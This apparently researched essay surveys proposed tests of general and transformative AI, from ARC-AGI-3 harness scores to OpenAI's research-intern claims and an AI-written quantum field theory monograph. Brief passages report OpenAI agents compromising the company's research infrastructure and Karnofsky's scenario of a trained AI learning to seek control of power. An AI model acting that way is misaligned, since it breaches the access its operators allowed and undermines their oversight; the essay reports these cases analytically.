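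The forecast about original AI research is harder to score because, as the author admitted, it had no clear test. The author would neither buy nor sell a bet on it at 65%. A model that finds a slightly faster way to train a network has arguably done some original research, but it is much harder to choose a worthwhile question and pursue it to a result that other researchers accept.

The author then tried to test this directly in *Numberwang*, a small pilot study from January 2025 in which models had to discover a hidden rule about lists of whole numbers by proposing and testing rules. Most did badly, although the best showed what the author called apparent signs of life. *General Reasoning in LLMs*, a later summary of the whole project, reports that models in a larger experiment could do research in invented miniature worlds, though unreliably. The author considered the question settled well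 enough to stop working on it, saw no fundamental barrier in the design of language models, and gave them an 85% chance of contributing meaningfully to AI research if progress continued as expected. The summary also gives an 80% chance that they will reach AGI, which it defines as doing most cognitive tasks as well as most people. This definition is based on the range of tasks a model can do, although the author had defined general reasoning by the ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

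### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the coloured grids but used harder rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 public competition solved 24% of the private tasks. Competition entries had to run within tight limits on computation. These limits did not apply to commercial models, and Google announced a score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026.

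The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid. Unlike the first two versions, it doesn't give the solver all the necessary information at the start. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win, and then make a plan. One game, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Later levels combine the same rules into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games with 183 levels between them, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use for official scores, and 55 private games for the competition.

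The scoring follows Chollet's definition more closely than a simple count of puzzles solved would. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisers count a player's actions on each level, including those spent exploring. They divide the typical number for people playing for the first time by this count, then square the result. If people typically need 20 actions and a model needs 40, the model scores 25% for the level. A player who uses fewer actions than is typical for people can score up to 115% on a level, and later levels count for more.

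ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and says that humans can solve every game, but an average person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the official logs for the public games that the average tester scored 48%, because some people got stuck and others took many more actions than the typical successful player.

When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. All of these are official scores from the same kind of minimal harness. The rise took less than six months, although Chollet's followers had expected unfamiliar games to hold up progress.

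### One model, two scores

ARC Prize announced two scores for Astra on the semi-private games on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to what the harness let the model remember.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model all the information needed to solve a game, and the model selects what to write in visible notes, which it can read on later turns. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation grows too long, this harness replaces the older part with a shorter version, which is called compaction.

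OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Preserving the reasoning and compacting the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

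ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six settings, which control how long it reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with extra reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. With extra reasoning off, Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

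TNW also corrected its own published comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. OpenAI's July harness also preserved reasoning and used compaction, but Sol scored only 38.3% with it. That was on the public games, where Sol's official score had been higher than on the semi-private ones. The harness must have helped Astra a great deal, but most of the gap between the two models remains. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a more extreme claim, reporting that score for Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16%. The company was promoting its own harness, and ARC Prize hasn't verified the result. The company probably used the public games, which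 any developer can study.

Given these results, calling the model general is incomplete without describing what it can remember. A person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly, so the Provider Adapter seems the fairer test of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize also has a reasonable case for the Standard harness, because that harness treats all companies alike and because the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed by deciding for itself what to write down, which Astra can do only some of the time.

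The claim should also specify what kind of learning the test measures. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is an efficient use of experience within a game, but Chollet's definition also counts prior experience, and no one has published how many similar games Astra trained on. The action count also leaves out monetary cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it covered all 55, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they completed.

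Astra's underlying network doesn't change when it learns during a game. In an interview with CMSWire, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that by "general" he meant general learning, the ability to acquire new knowledge in any domain. The interviewer objected that current models have a "goldfish brain". GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because of this weakness. A model could have the same weakness and still score 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

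ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Its next tests may cover open-ended innovation. The results are still strong evidence against the view that language models can't reason about anything new. A critic could argue that they handle only certain kinds of new problems, but would now have to specify which kinds they can't handle.

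### General intelligence as all or nothing

Most people in this argument treat the ability to handle new problems as a matter of degree, but Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, thinks a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it. He compares it to Turing-completeness, the all-or-nothing property that makes a computer general-purpose. He thinks general intelligence consists of the ability to build a representation of any new situation and the ability to plan with that representation.

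Ruthenis thought the language models he had seen in 2023 lacked this ability. In his view, they had an enormous stock of ready-made methods with blanks to fill in. Such a model can do algebra with a variable called "vulpnftj", a name it has never seen, because its method works for any name. He thought everything else the models did was a more elaborate version of this, so they could adapt in ways that training had prepared them for but couldn't create a new kind of method.

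One objection is that Turing-completeness is a very low bar. Computers cleared it decades ago, and people have since combined them with planning programs without producing anything like a human mind. Ruthenis replies that Turing-completeness is only a precondition, and that the hard part is a planner able to use any new idea. Another critic accepts that there may be a threshold, but expects the underlying abilities to improve gradually, so that nothing dramatic would happen when a system crossed it.

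The ARC-AGI-3 results fit the gradual picture better. ARC Prize noticed something like a switch within individual games. Once a leading model has understood the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. But successive models understood more and more of the games. Ruthenis could answer that the general part of a mind may start out weak and barely affect behaviour, a possibility he allowed for. But nearly any pattern of scores would then fit his theory, and testing it would require a way to look inside the network.

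If he is right, the safe scientific tool that Razied hoped for is also impossible, because a system that can invent a new field of mathematics would already have the abilities it needs to deceive people.

### People as specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and their co-authors, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, reject the assumption, shared by both sides, that humans are general. They argue that people are good at what mattered for their ancestors' survival, such as moving about and planning, and can't see how much lies outside that. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but a fairly simple program can beat him. They conclude that humans are bad at chess, and that Carlsen only looks good compared with other humans.

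Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is what Legg and Hutter's formula measures. They argued that a human brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Superhuman adaptable intelligence is a proposed goal for AI. A system would have it if it could learn to beat humans at anything important that humans do, and could also learn useful things that humans can't do at all. The measure would be how quickly the system learned a new task. Its proponents prefer this to a list of what a system can already do, since such a list never ends.

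Part of the case for this proposal rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method is best for every possible problem. This support is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem gives problems with no pattern the same weight as all others, and people don't need a machine that can learn noise. The proposal also requires somebody to decide which tasks are "important", much as other proposals require somebody to decide which tasks are "cognitive".

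Goldfeder and colleagues are closer to Chollet than they suggest, since both measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. They call his definition inconsistent because he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, but much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to use the word "general". If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, a model doesn't have to be general to matter, which was also Razied's reason for asking about level.

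### Reinventing a missing field

During the discussion of Ruthenis's argument, a critic suggested testing whether a model could reinvent a scientific field, such as complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A developer would remove everything about the field from the training data, then give the finished model the questions that led people to create it.

In February 2026, Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported that Hassabis had proposed a version of this test. He would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he said, that would be AGI. The cutoff falls after Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity and his first papers on gravity and light, so the model would have some of Einstein's own hints.

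Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, likewise propose testing whether an AI can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, expects this to be very hard for language models. He thinks they are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at formal proof, but have no mechanism for producing a new explanation when little data suggests it. His example is general relativity. In 1911, the main observation that Newton's theory of gravity couldn't explain was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit.

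Passing Hassabis's test would be impressive if the training data contained no later text, but failing it would be much less informative. Far less text was written before 1911 than a modern model learns from, so the system might fail simply because it had learned too little. Thousands of physicists had access to the same knowledge in 1911 and didn't find the theory either.

Removing a single field from modern text would leave much more to learn from, but a field's ideas also appear in writing about other things. Complexity theory, for example, turns up in programming manuals, lecture notes, novels and jokes. In the discussion under the 2024 post, the author thought leading companies were unlikely to attempt this soon, because it would take a lot of work and they had shown no interest.

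Researchers have mostly tried or proposed substitutes that are easier to run. Yin (2024), in *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist*, suggests seven discoveries for an AI to make without human knowledge of the subject, including working out from observations of the sky that the planets orbit the Sun. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, rewrite landmark ideas as puzzles without their technical terms and ask models to find the solutions again. This test is easy to run on any model, but it has the opposite weakness to disguised blocks world, because the model has already read the answer and may recognise the problem despite the new wording.

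Google DeepMind came closer to testing a model on a subject missing from its training when it gave Gemini a grammar book and a dictionary of Kalamang in the prompt and asked it to translate. Gemini's training data had contained little or no Kalamang. A sceptic in the same discussion interpreted the human ratings as showing that the model was fairly close to a person when translating into Kalamang, but much worse when translating out of it. Learning a language from a grammar book does test the ability to handle something new, although someone else had already worked out the grammar.

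Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing models on discoveries made after their training data ends. Nobody has to remove anything from the training data, and the model can have read everything that human researchers had. Each discovery works as a test only until a new model trains on it, so testers have to keep finding new ones. Unsolved problems avoid that difficulty, although people disagree about whether solving one shows generality.

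## Scientific output and its rivals as the sign of impactful AI

A model could change the world without being general in any of the senses that people argue about. Karnofsky (2021) made this case in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, ten months before Razied's comment. He was trying to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution did. He focused on one kind of AI that he thought could do this, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement (PASTA), which is any AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

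Karnofsky wanted to avoid what he called the "unnecessary baggage" of AGI. A PASTA does not have to resemble a human mind or even be a single system. It could be one AI that writes papers, another that looks for mistakes in them and a third that divides up the work, as long as together they could do everything that used to need a person.

Later events support his decision to ignore human likeness. For decades people treated the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages, as a landmark for AI. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that models had passed the popular version of the test and that "not much about the world changed".

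### Why research could feed on itself

Karnofsky expected more from science because he thought the number of available minds limited its progress. Computers help with research, but people still have to do the parts that computers can't, and the human population grows slowly. A company could make as many copies of a PASTA as it could pay for the hardware to run. Some of the copies could then look for cheaper ways to run AI, and the savings would pay for more copies.

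Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI researchers, and a year of their work makes AI cheap enough to run 20% more of them on the same budget. If they repeat that gain every year, the company will have about 6,200 after ten years. It might have far more, since 6,000 researchers should find improvements faster than 1,000. But if the easy improvements run out and each year's gain is half the previous one, the company will never have 1,500. Karnofsky thought that AI only as good as people at making more PASTA could set off explosive progress. His view assumes that improvements do not run out this quickly.

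His definition also requires AI to do essentially all of the work. If a project takes 100 days and AI cuts 90 of them to almost nothing, people still need ten days for the rest, so the project can go at most ten times faster. If AI cuts 99 of the days to almost nothing, the project can go at most a hundred times faster.

Karnofsky thought PASTA could also be dangerous because of how developers might train it. His deliberately crude example was an AI that downloads papers and designs experiments while human judges score how much it speeds up science. Training would strengthen whatever earned high scores. The developers might see that the AI worked but not know what it was aiming for, and it might have learned to seek control of electric power because that had usually gone along with success. This AI is much closer to the open-ended reward maximiser that Razied wanted to make taboo than to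 the tool that only predicts text, from which Razied had hoped to get science.

### A forecast that nobody can score

A commenter on Karnofsky's follow-up post, *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), complained that nobody could tell when Karnofsky's forecasts had come true. The world economy almost tripled during the 80 years of the Industrial Revolution, from about 1760 to 1840, but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Ordinary software was essential to the later growth, so by one reading it has already been transformative. A stricter definition requires software to make the world economy grow ten times faster, but that would exclude an AI that gradually took control of society while the economy grew by 1% a year.

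The commenter also pointed out that the definition of PASTA does not specify how much faster science has to go. Past scientists might think computers had already taken over most of their work, since computers now do the calculations, simulations and illustrations. The commenter expected automation to continue at a familiar pace, with the step from 90% to 99% taking years. That step might eventually make research ten times faster, but if it took decades, it would look much like ordinary progress.

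Karnofsky agreed that "transformative AI" was vague, and that he could not just hand the question to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. He still thought the term described something important, and he knew of no better way to describe it. He also believed that enough automation would make science advance faster than it ever has, though he did not claim to have proved this. The commenter asked why such a vague definition was good enough for predicting the year transformative AI would arrive. Karnofsky had given it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

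The objection holds for borderline cases, but the forecast still has some meaning. If AI developed a century's worth of medicines in five years, hardly anyone would argue about the definition. The definition is harder to apply when AI does a growing share of research and people do the rest, which describes 2026 fairly well.

### From a research intern to quantum gravity

People who want a clearer test have usually named a particular scientific achievement. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". Even the proof took much longer. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, which had defeated mathematicians since the 1930s. People had thought of the conjecture, so the program proved the theorem but did not discover it.

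Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist, set a higher standard. The goal of his Nobel Turing Challenge is to build, by 2050, a highly autonomous AI whose science is "indistinguishable from the quality of that performed by the best human scientists". Some of its discoveries should deserve a Nobel Prize.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described "powerful AI" as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It could also work alone on a task for days or weeks, using the same software as a person working from home. Amodei preferred the term "powerful AI" to "AGI", but his description requires great range and very high ability.

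In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the physicist David Deutsch, who doubted that language models were on the way to general intelligence, whether he would change his mind if a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen the problem. A theory of quantum gravity would reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, which physicists have been trying to do for most of a century. Deutsch said that this would convince him, and Altman accepted it as the test.

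OpenAI's own targets are more modest. The Information reported that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted in autumn 2025 that AI would do AI research at an intern's level by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. According to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, the 2028 AI researcher would come up with research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

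The table puts these proposals in a rough order of difficulty, starting with the easiest.

| Threshold | What the AI must do | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern | Well-defined tasks, some of which would take a person days | The task, directions and judgment of the results |
| Textbook test | A sound physics textbook | The physics, which others have already worked out |
| Paper test | The correct paper behind an abstract | The question and usually the result |
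| Simon and Newell | One important new theorem and its proof | Nothing, if "discover" includes finding the question |
| Automated researcher | Its own research questions and experiments | Priorities and some supervision |
| Kitano | Science as good as the best scientists' | Very little |
| Amodei | Work above Nobel level in most relevant fields | A goal |
| Altman and Deutsch | A theory of quantum gravity, and an account of how it found one | Existing physics |
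| PASTA | All the human work behind faster science | Nothing essential |

A model working as an intern can ask for help when it gets stuck, but a textbook or paper has to be right when the model hands it over. The textbook and paper tests both belong in the lower half because neither requires the model to choose a question worth answering. Razied's phrase "novel scientific research" could refer to anything from a minor new result to a theory of quantum gravity.

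The order near the bottom of the table is much less certain. A system that solved quantum gravity might be no use in a biology laboratory. A PASTA might never have an idea worthy of a Nobel Prize and still speed up science enormously, because it could do the work of a million competent researchers on problems that nobody has had time for.

AI may not pass these thresholds in the order people find natural. Karnofsky thought it would be convenient if AI passed a school science exam, then earned a doctorate, and then did prize-winning research, with years between the steps. But AI beat the best human chess player in 1997, long before it could reliably tell cats from dogs in pictures. A model might therefore prove an important theorem before it could write a dependable textbook.

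### What OpenAI's research intern could do

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements and used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them.

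The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. People set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to train larger versions of a system or release it. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, which allows for a lot of supervision because interns need it too. The figure on how often people stepped in covers tasks that fit within a working day, so it is weak evidence of how independently the agents handle work lasting several days.

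Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noted that Pachocki had published an essay at the same time about the dangers of faster progress. Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Both OpenAI pieces discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, suspected that recursive self-improvement was OpenAI's "new AGI".

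OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimated how often agents finished tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a training run, 35% when launching one and 25% when writing code for the software that runs finished models.

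*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarizes the last of these results as a 75% failure rate. That could mislead readers, because an agent that needs a person's correction to succeed has not failed. The rise since March is also hard to interpret. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026), so the agents may have improved less than the figures suggest.

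OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from, a more useful question for telling an intern from a scientist. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers responsible for the first stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Infobae adds that the researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

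These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to say who came up with an idea in a long conversation. Still, they suggest that agents had begun to contribute ideas in at least one area by late 2026. Some researchers complained that the agents lacked "research taste", a sense of which questions are worth pursuing, and produced poor work that people had to check closely. One had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

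### Money as the measure

Most people do not work in science, and an AI that took over half the world's office jobs would matter even if it never discovered anything. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That work includes research, but also bookkeeping, translation and selling insurance.

Economic definitions have the advantage that customers do much of the testing. A firm that pays an AI to handle insurance claims will notice if it makes expensive mistakes or needs constant checking, and will eventually stop paying. A scientific prize depends on a committee's opinion, and a discovery may be one lucky result in thousands of attempts. Repeated sales are better evidence that a system works reliably at a price people will accept.

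OpenAI and Microsoft tried to put a definition of AGI into a contract. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces this effort from 2019, when OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" with Microsoft as its preferred partner. For years, under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, a term that OpenAI's charter defined only loosely.

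In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate all the profit it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, the companies added an independent panel of experts to check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They confirmed in February 2026 that the definition had not changed.

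Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had replaced these terms with an amended agreement that has fixed dates. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Willison took the wording about progress to mean that the AGI clause had been removed, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal.

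The $100 billion test was more precise than the charter, but it was a poor measure of AI's effect on the world. A company might earn that much from advertising, or never earn it because its rivals cut their prices. If a model designed a cheap malaria vaccine and the company gave the design away, the company would make no profit from it. The contract also referred to the ability to generate the money, so someone would still have had to predict future profits.

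Measures that cover the whole economy avoid some of these faults. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a review for European policymakers, describes one that is met when AI does most of the world's full-time jobs or accounts for more than half of the world's wages. Another common proposal is world economic growth of 10% a year. The importance of an AI that met either standard would be hard to deny. But both measures would show the change only after it had happened, which is too late for a government that wants to prepare.

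### Harm without discovery

Some people would rather watch for dangerous or independent action. One of CFG's standards is that AI irreversibly changes who holds power or how secure people are, perhaps through constant surveillance or autonomous weapons. METR tests how well AI systems work on their own, and its briefing *AGI* reserves that label for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects lasting months. But METR warns that systems short of this could already create some of the same risks to a lesser degree, including cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control.

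A system could lack research taste and still be a good attacker. It can attack without discovering anything, by breaking into a computer through a weakness that the owner never repaired or by sending thousands of people the same fraudulent message. Most of its attempts can fail as long as one succeeds, and it usually finds out quickly which one did. A scientist, by contrast, may spend months on a question before finding out that it was a bad one.

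Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 gave this argument some support. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The incident also affected Hugging Face. OpenAI's September report described both the incident and how often people had to help its agents with research. So OpenAI's agents could cause a serious security breach when they could not reliably finish a day's research alone.

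Hacking is skilled technical work, though, and some of the worst harms would require science. METR cites a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model in which evaluators preferred the model's instructions for making chemical and biological weapons to those of experts 72% of the time. Somebody trying to build a working weapon from convincing instructions would still run into many of the practical problems that slow down ordinary laboratory research.

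Developers' safety rules combine the two approaches. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for AI self-improvement and for biology and chemistry. The self-improvement rating measures a kind of scientific ability, but OpenAI treats that ability as a risk.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about which effects of AI people care about, but some is about whether models have passed even the easier tests, partly because a result can look like a discovery when it is not one. In October 2025, OpenAI managers announced that GPT-5 had solved several open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians soon found that it had located existing solutions in old papers, and the managers deleted their posts. The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil* reports that one of them, Kevin Weil, now speaks more cautiously and thinks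 models are not yet ready to make groundbreaking discoveries. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim about its research intern the way mathematicians checked this one, because the tasks took place inside the company.

It is also unclear whether a system has to be general to pass. McCune's program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 and could do almost nothing else. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, although it can't write a letter. These examples show that a narrow system can produce important science when people choose the problem and build the system around it, but not that it could choose the problem itself. Deutsch would want an explanation of that choice before he accepted a theory of quantum gravity as evidence of general intelligence. Karnofsky thought PASTA might be narrower than AGI, but it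 would still need considerable range to do every research job that now needs a person.

CFG gives a reason to think generality may not matter much for impact. People can use AI where it is strongest and avoid its weaknesses, so a system with serious gaps can still have large effects. This is convincing when someone can split the work into separate parts, but less so for a long project in which one bad early decision spoils everything that follows.

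It is hard to know whether passing a scientific test would change much outside science. Weil does not think that speeding up research requires "Einstein-level reimagining of an entire field", and says that finding forgotten answers already saves scientists time. OpenAI was more cautious in its September report. It expected overall progress to rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because computing power is limited and because the work that AI cannot do takes up more of people's time as AI does the rest. If those limits are severe, a model could pass the paper test thousands of times with little effect on daily life. A drug that a model designs in an afternoon still has to go through trials, and doctors may have to follow patients for years to learn whether it helps them live longer.

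## Can a model write a physics textbook?

The closest attempt so far at Razied's textbook test is a 2026 project on quantum field theory, the framework physicists use to describe particles and the forces between them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the text, supervised by Xi Yin, a string theorist at Harvard.

The project page for Yin's *Notes on Quantum Field Theory* describes a plan for twenty volumes. By early June, twelve were far enough along to print, with 157 chapters on topics from the basic rules for quantum fields to the radiation that black holes should give off. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University and has written a textbook on quantum mechanics, reported in his blog post *The First AI QFT Textbook* (Woit, 2026) that the files he downloaded came to 3,527 pages.

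Woit called it a textbook, but Yin's page describes a "comprehensive multi-volume monograph", a detailed work for specialists. Some of the criticism is therefore unfair to Yin, who may not have meant the book for beginners. The criticism is still relevant to Razied's proposed textbook test, because a model that can write only a monograph has not passed it.

### A patch every ten minutes

Woit noticed that the latest change was six minutes old and assumed Yin was at his desk. A commenter called Marko pointed out that the changes were too large and too frequent for a person to have made. Batches of 300 or more lines had been arriving several times an hour, day and night, for at least three days. Marko estimated about 1,000 batches a week, or one every ten minutes, over three or four weeks. He thought Yin had probably written a script that repeatedly asked GPT-5.5 to read the manuscript, suggest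 an improvement and make the change. The project's public record shows how often changes arrived, but Marko was guessing about the script.

By the next morning, Woit's copy had grown by 57 pages. At Marko's rate, about a hundred batches would have arrived overnight, changing some 30,000 lines in total. If those lines had all been new text, they would have filled several hundred pages, so most of the changes must have replaced existing text or gone into unprinted files, such as planning notes.

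Woit later added that the public version had been frozen and that work had moved to a place not named in the announcement. He had guessed that OpenAI was paying Yin to write the book. Yin did join the company but left in early November after about five months, as the Chinese technology site 量子位 reported in *中科大少年班天才离职OpenAI，哈佛史上最年轻华人正教授，只待了5个月* (2026). But the job became public only at the end of May. If Marko's dates are right, the automatic changes had started two or three weeks earlier, so the project may have begun as Yin's own.

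### What Woit and Moore found

Woit had only skimmed the manuscript, but he was sure that nobody could learn the subject from it. He conceded that parts of it might help experts the way a badly written research monograph does.

Woit's main argument was that writing a good textbook requires noticing when to abandon an explanation, and he thought an AI would need some way of doing this. In his own writing, he would start with one idea of how to explain a topic, find a clearer one halfway through, and throw out much of what he had written. He once spent days on a calculation in which the plus and minus signs did not match, until he realised that he had been thinking about the wrong mathematical space. Correcting each sign would have left the real mistake in the book. GPT-5.5 had instead gathered many inconsistent approaches from the literature, and he compared it to a not very talented graduate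 student with instant access to everything ever published.

A model could work differently from Woit, by writing ten complete versions of a chapter and keeping the clearest. But it would need much the same skill as he does, because it would have to recognise the clearest version.

Gregory Moore, a physicist at Rutgers University, read small parts of the manuscript that cover his own research and described problems in two of them.

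One of the mistakes is simple enough to explain. Physicists often study a two-dimensional quantum theory on the surface of a doughnut. They can imagine cutting through the doughnut's tube, twisting one end through a full turn and gluing it back. The surface is the same as before, but each type of state in the theory picks up a phase, which works like the angle of a clock hand. As a fraction of a full turn, the angle is

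$$h-\frac{c}{24}$$

where h depends on the type of state and c is a fixed number for the whole theory. GPT-5.5 left out the c/24.

In a standard model of a magnet at its critical temperature, c is 1/2, so the missing term is 1/48 of a turn, or 7.5 degrees. Leaving it out moves every hand by the same amount, so comparisons between hands are unaffected. But a certain sequence of operations with three twists has to give the same result as another sequence with no twists, because both leave the doughnut described in the same way. Without the c/24, the two results differ by 22.5 degrees.

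Moore considered this one of the minor problems. He was more concerned that the same section left out what he considered the main issue. Waves in these theories travel left or right, and a complete theory needs a set of numbers that ties the two halves together. The manuscript did not explain how to find those numbers. The next section had "modular tensor category" in its title but never defined the term.

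The other passage covered a relation between two sets of numbers that mathematicians use to tell four-dimensional shapes apart. Moore expected the formula to contain two sums, one for each of two special points in the underlying physics, and thought the manuscript's equation was "seriously wrong", if he was reading it correctly. The passage also left out the argument physicists use to derive the relation, which he thought was the most important thing to explain. He did not see how anyone who didn't already know the literature could follow it.

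Moore asked why he should trust the rest if the parts he knew best had such faults. The worry is reasonable, but readers can't calculate an error rate from his comment because he didn't say how many passages he had read without finding a problem. His examples also come from some of the most advanced material in the book.

The manuscript was also changing quickly. Moore found the four-dimensional material in chapter 112, while Yin's list of contents from early June has it in chapter 109. Because the chapter numbers changed, a reader would have to locate the equation again before checking whether GPT-5.5 later corrected it.

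Before accepting a change, contributors to Yin's project were supposed to run a program that checked the text for problems and, if the change affected signs or other conventions, scripts that checked the algebra. A short script could have caught the missing c/24 by working out both sequences of operations and comparing the results, but a script that detects a missing main point is much harder to write. Matthew Schwartz, another Harvard physicist and the author of a widely used textbook on quantum field theory, reports in *Vibe physics* that he also needed expert knowledge to judge Claude's accuracy when he supervised it on a research project.

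### Does repeated rewriting converge?

If Marko was right about the script, Yin's project tested whether a model can improve a text indefinitely by rewriting it. Marko doubted that it could, because physicists have found many good ways to present the same topic and he expected GPT-5.5 to keep switching between them.

Arkadiusz Jadczyk, another commenter, was more hopeful. He compared repeated rewriting to applying a mathematical rule again and again to its own output. Sometimes the results settle towards one value. If the rule is "take the average of the number and 10", then 2 becomes 6, 8, 9 and 9.5, getting ever closer to 10. But if the rule is "subtract the number from 10", the results alternate between 2 and 8 forever. Jadczyk thought rewriting could do either, but that with a skilled person in charge it might in principle approach a text that was logically coherent and as clear as possible.

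Dave Renfro instead compared the text to a ball that rolls over a surface full of hollows and comes to rest in one of them. The text would stop changing, but where it settled would depend heavily on how the instructions balanced clarity against completeness. On this view, a text can converge without becoming especially good.

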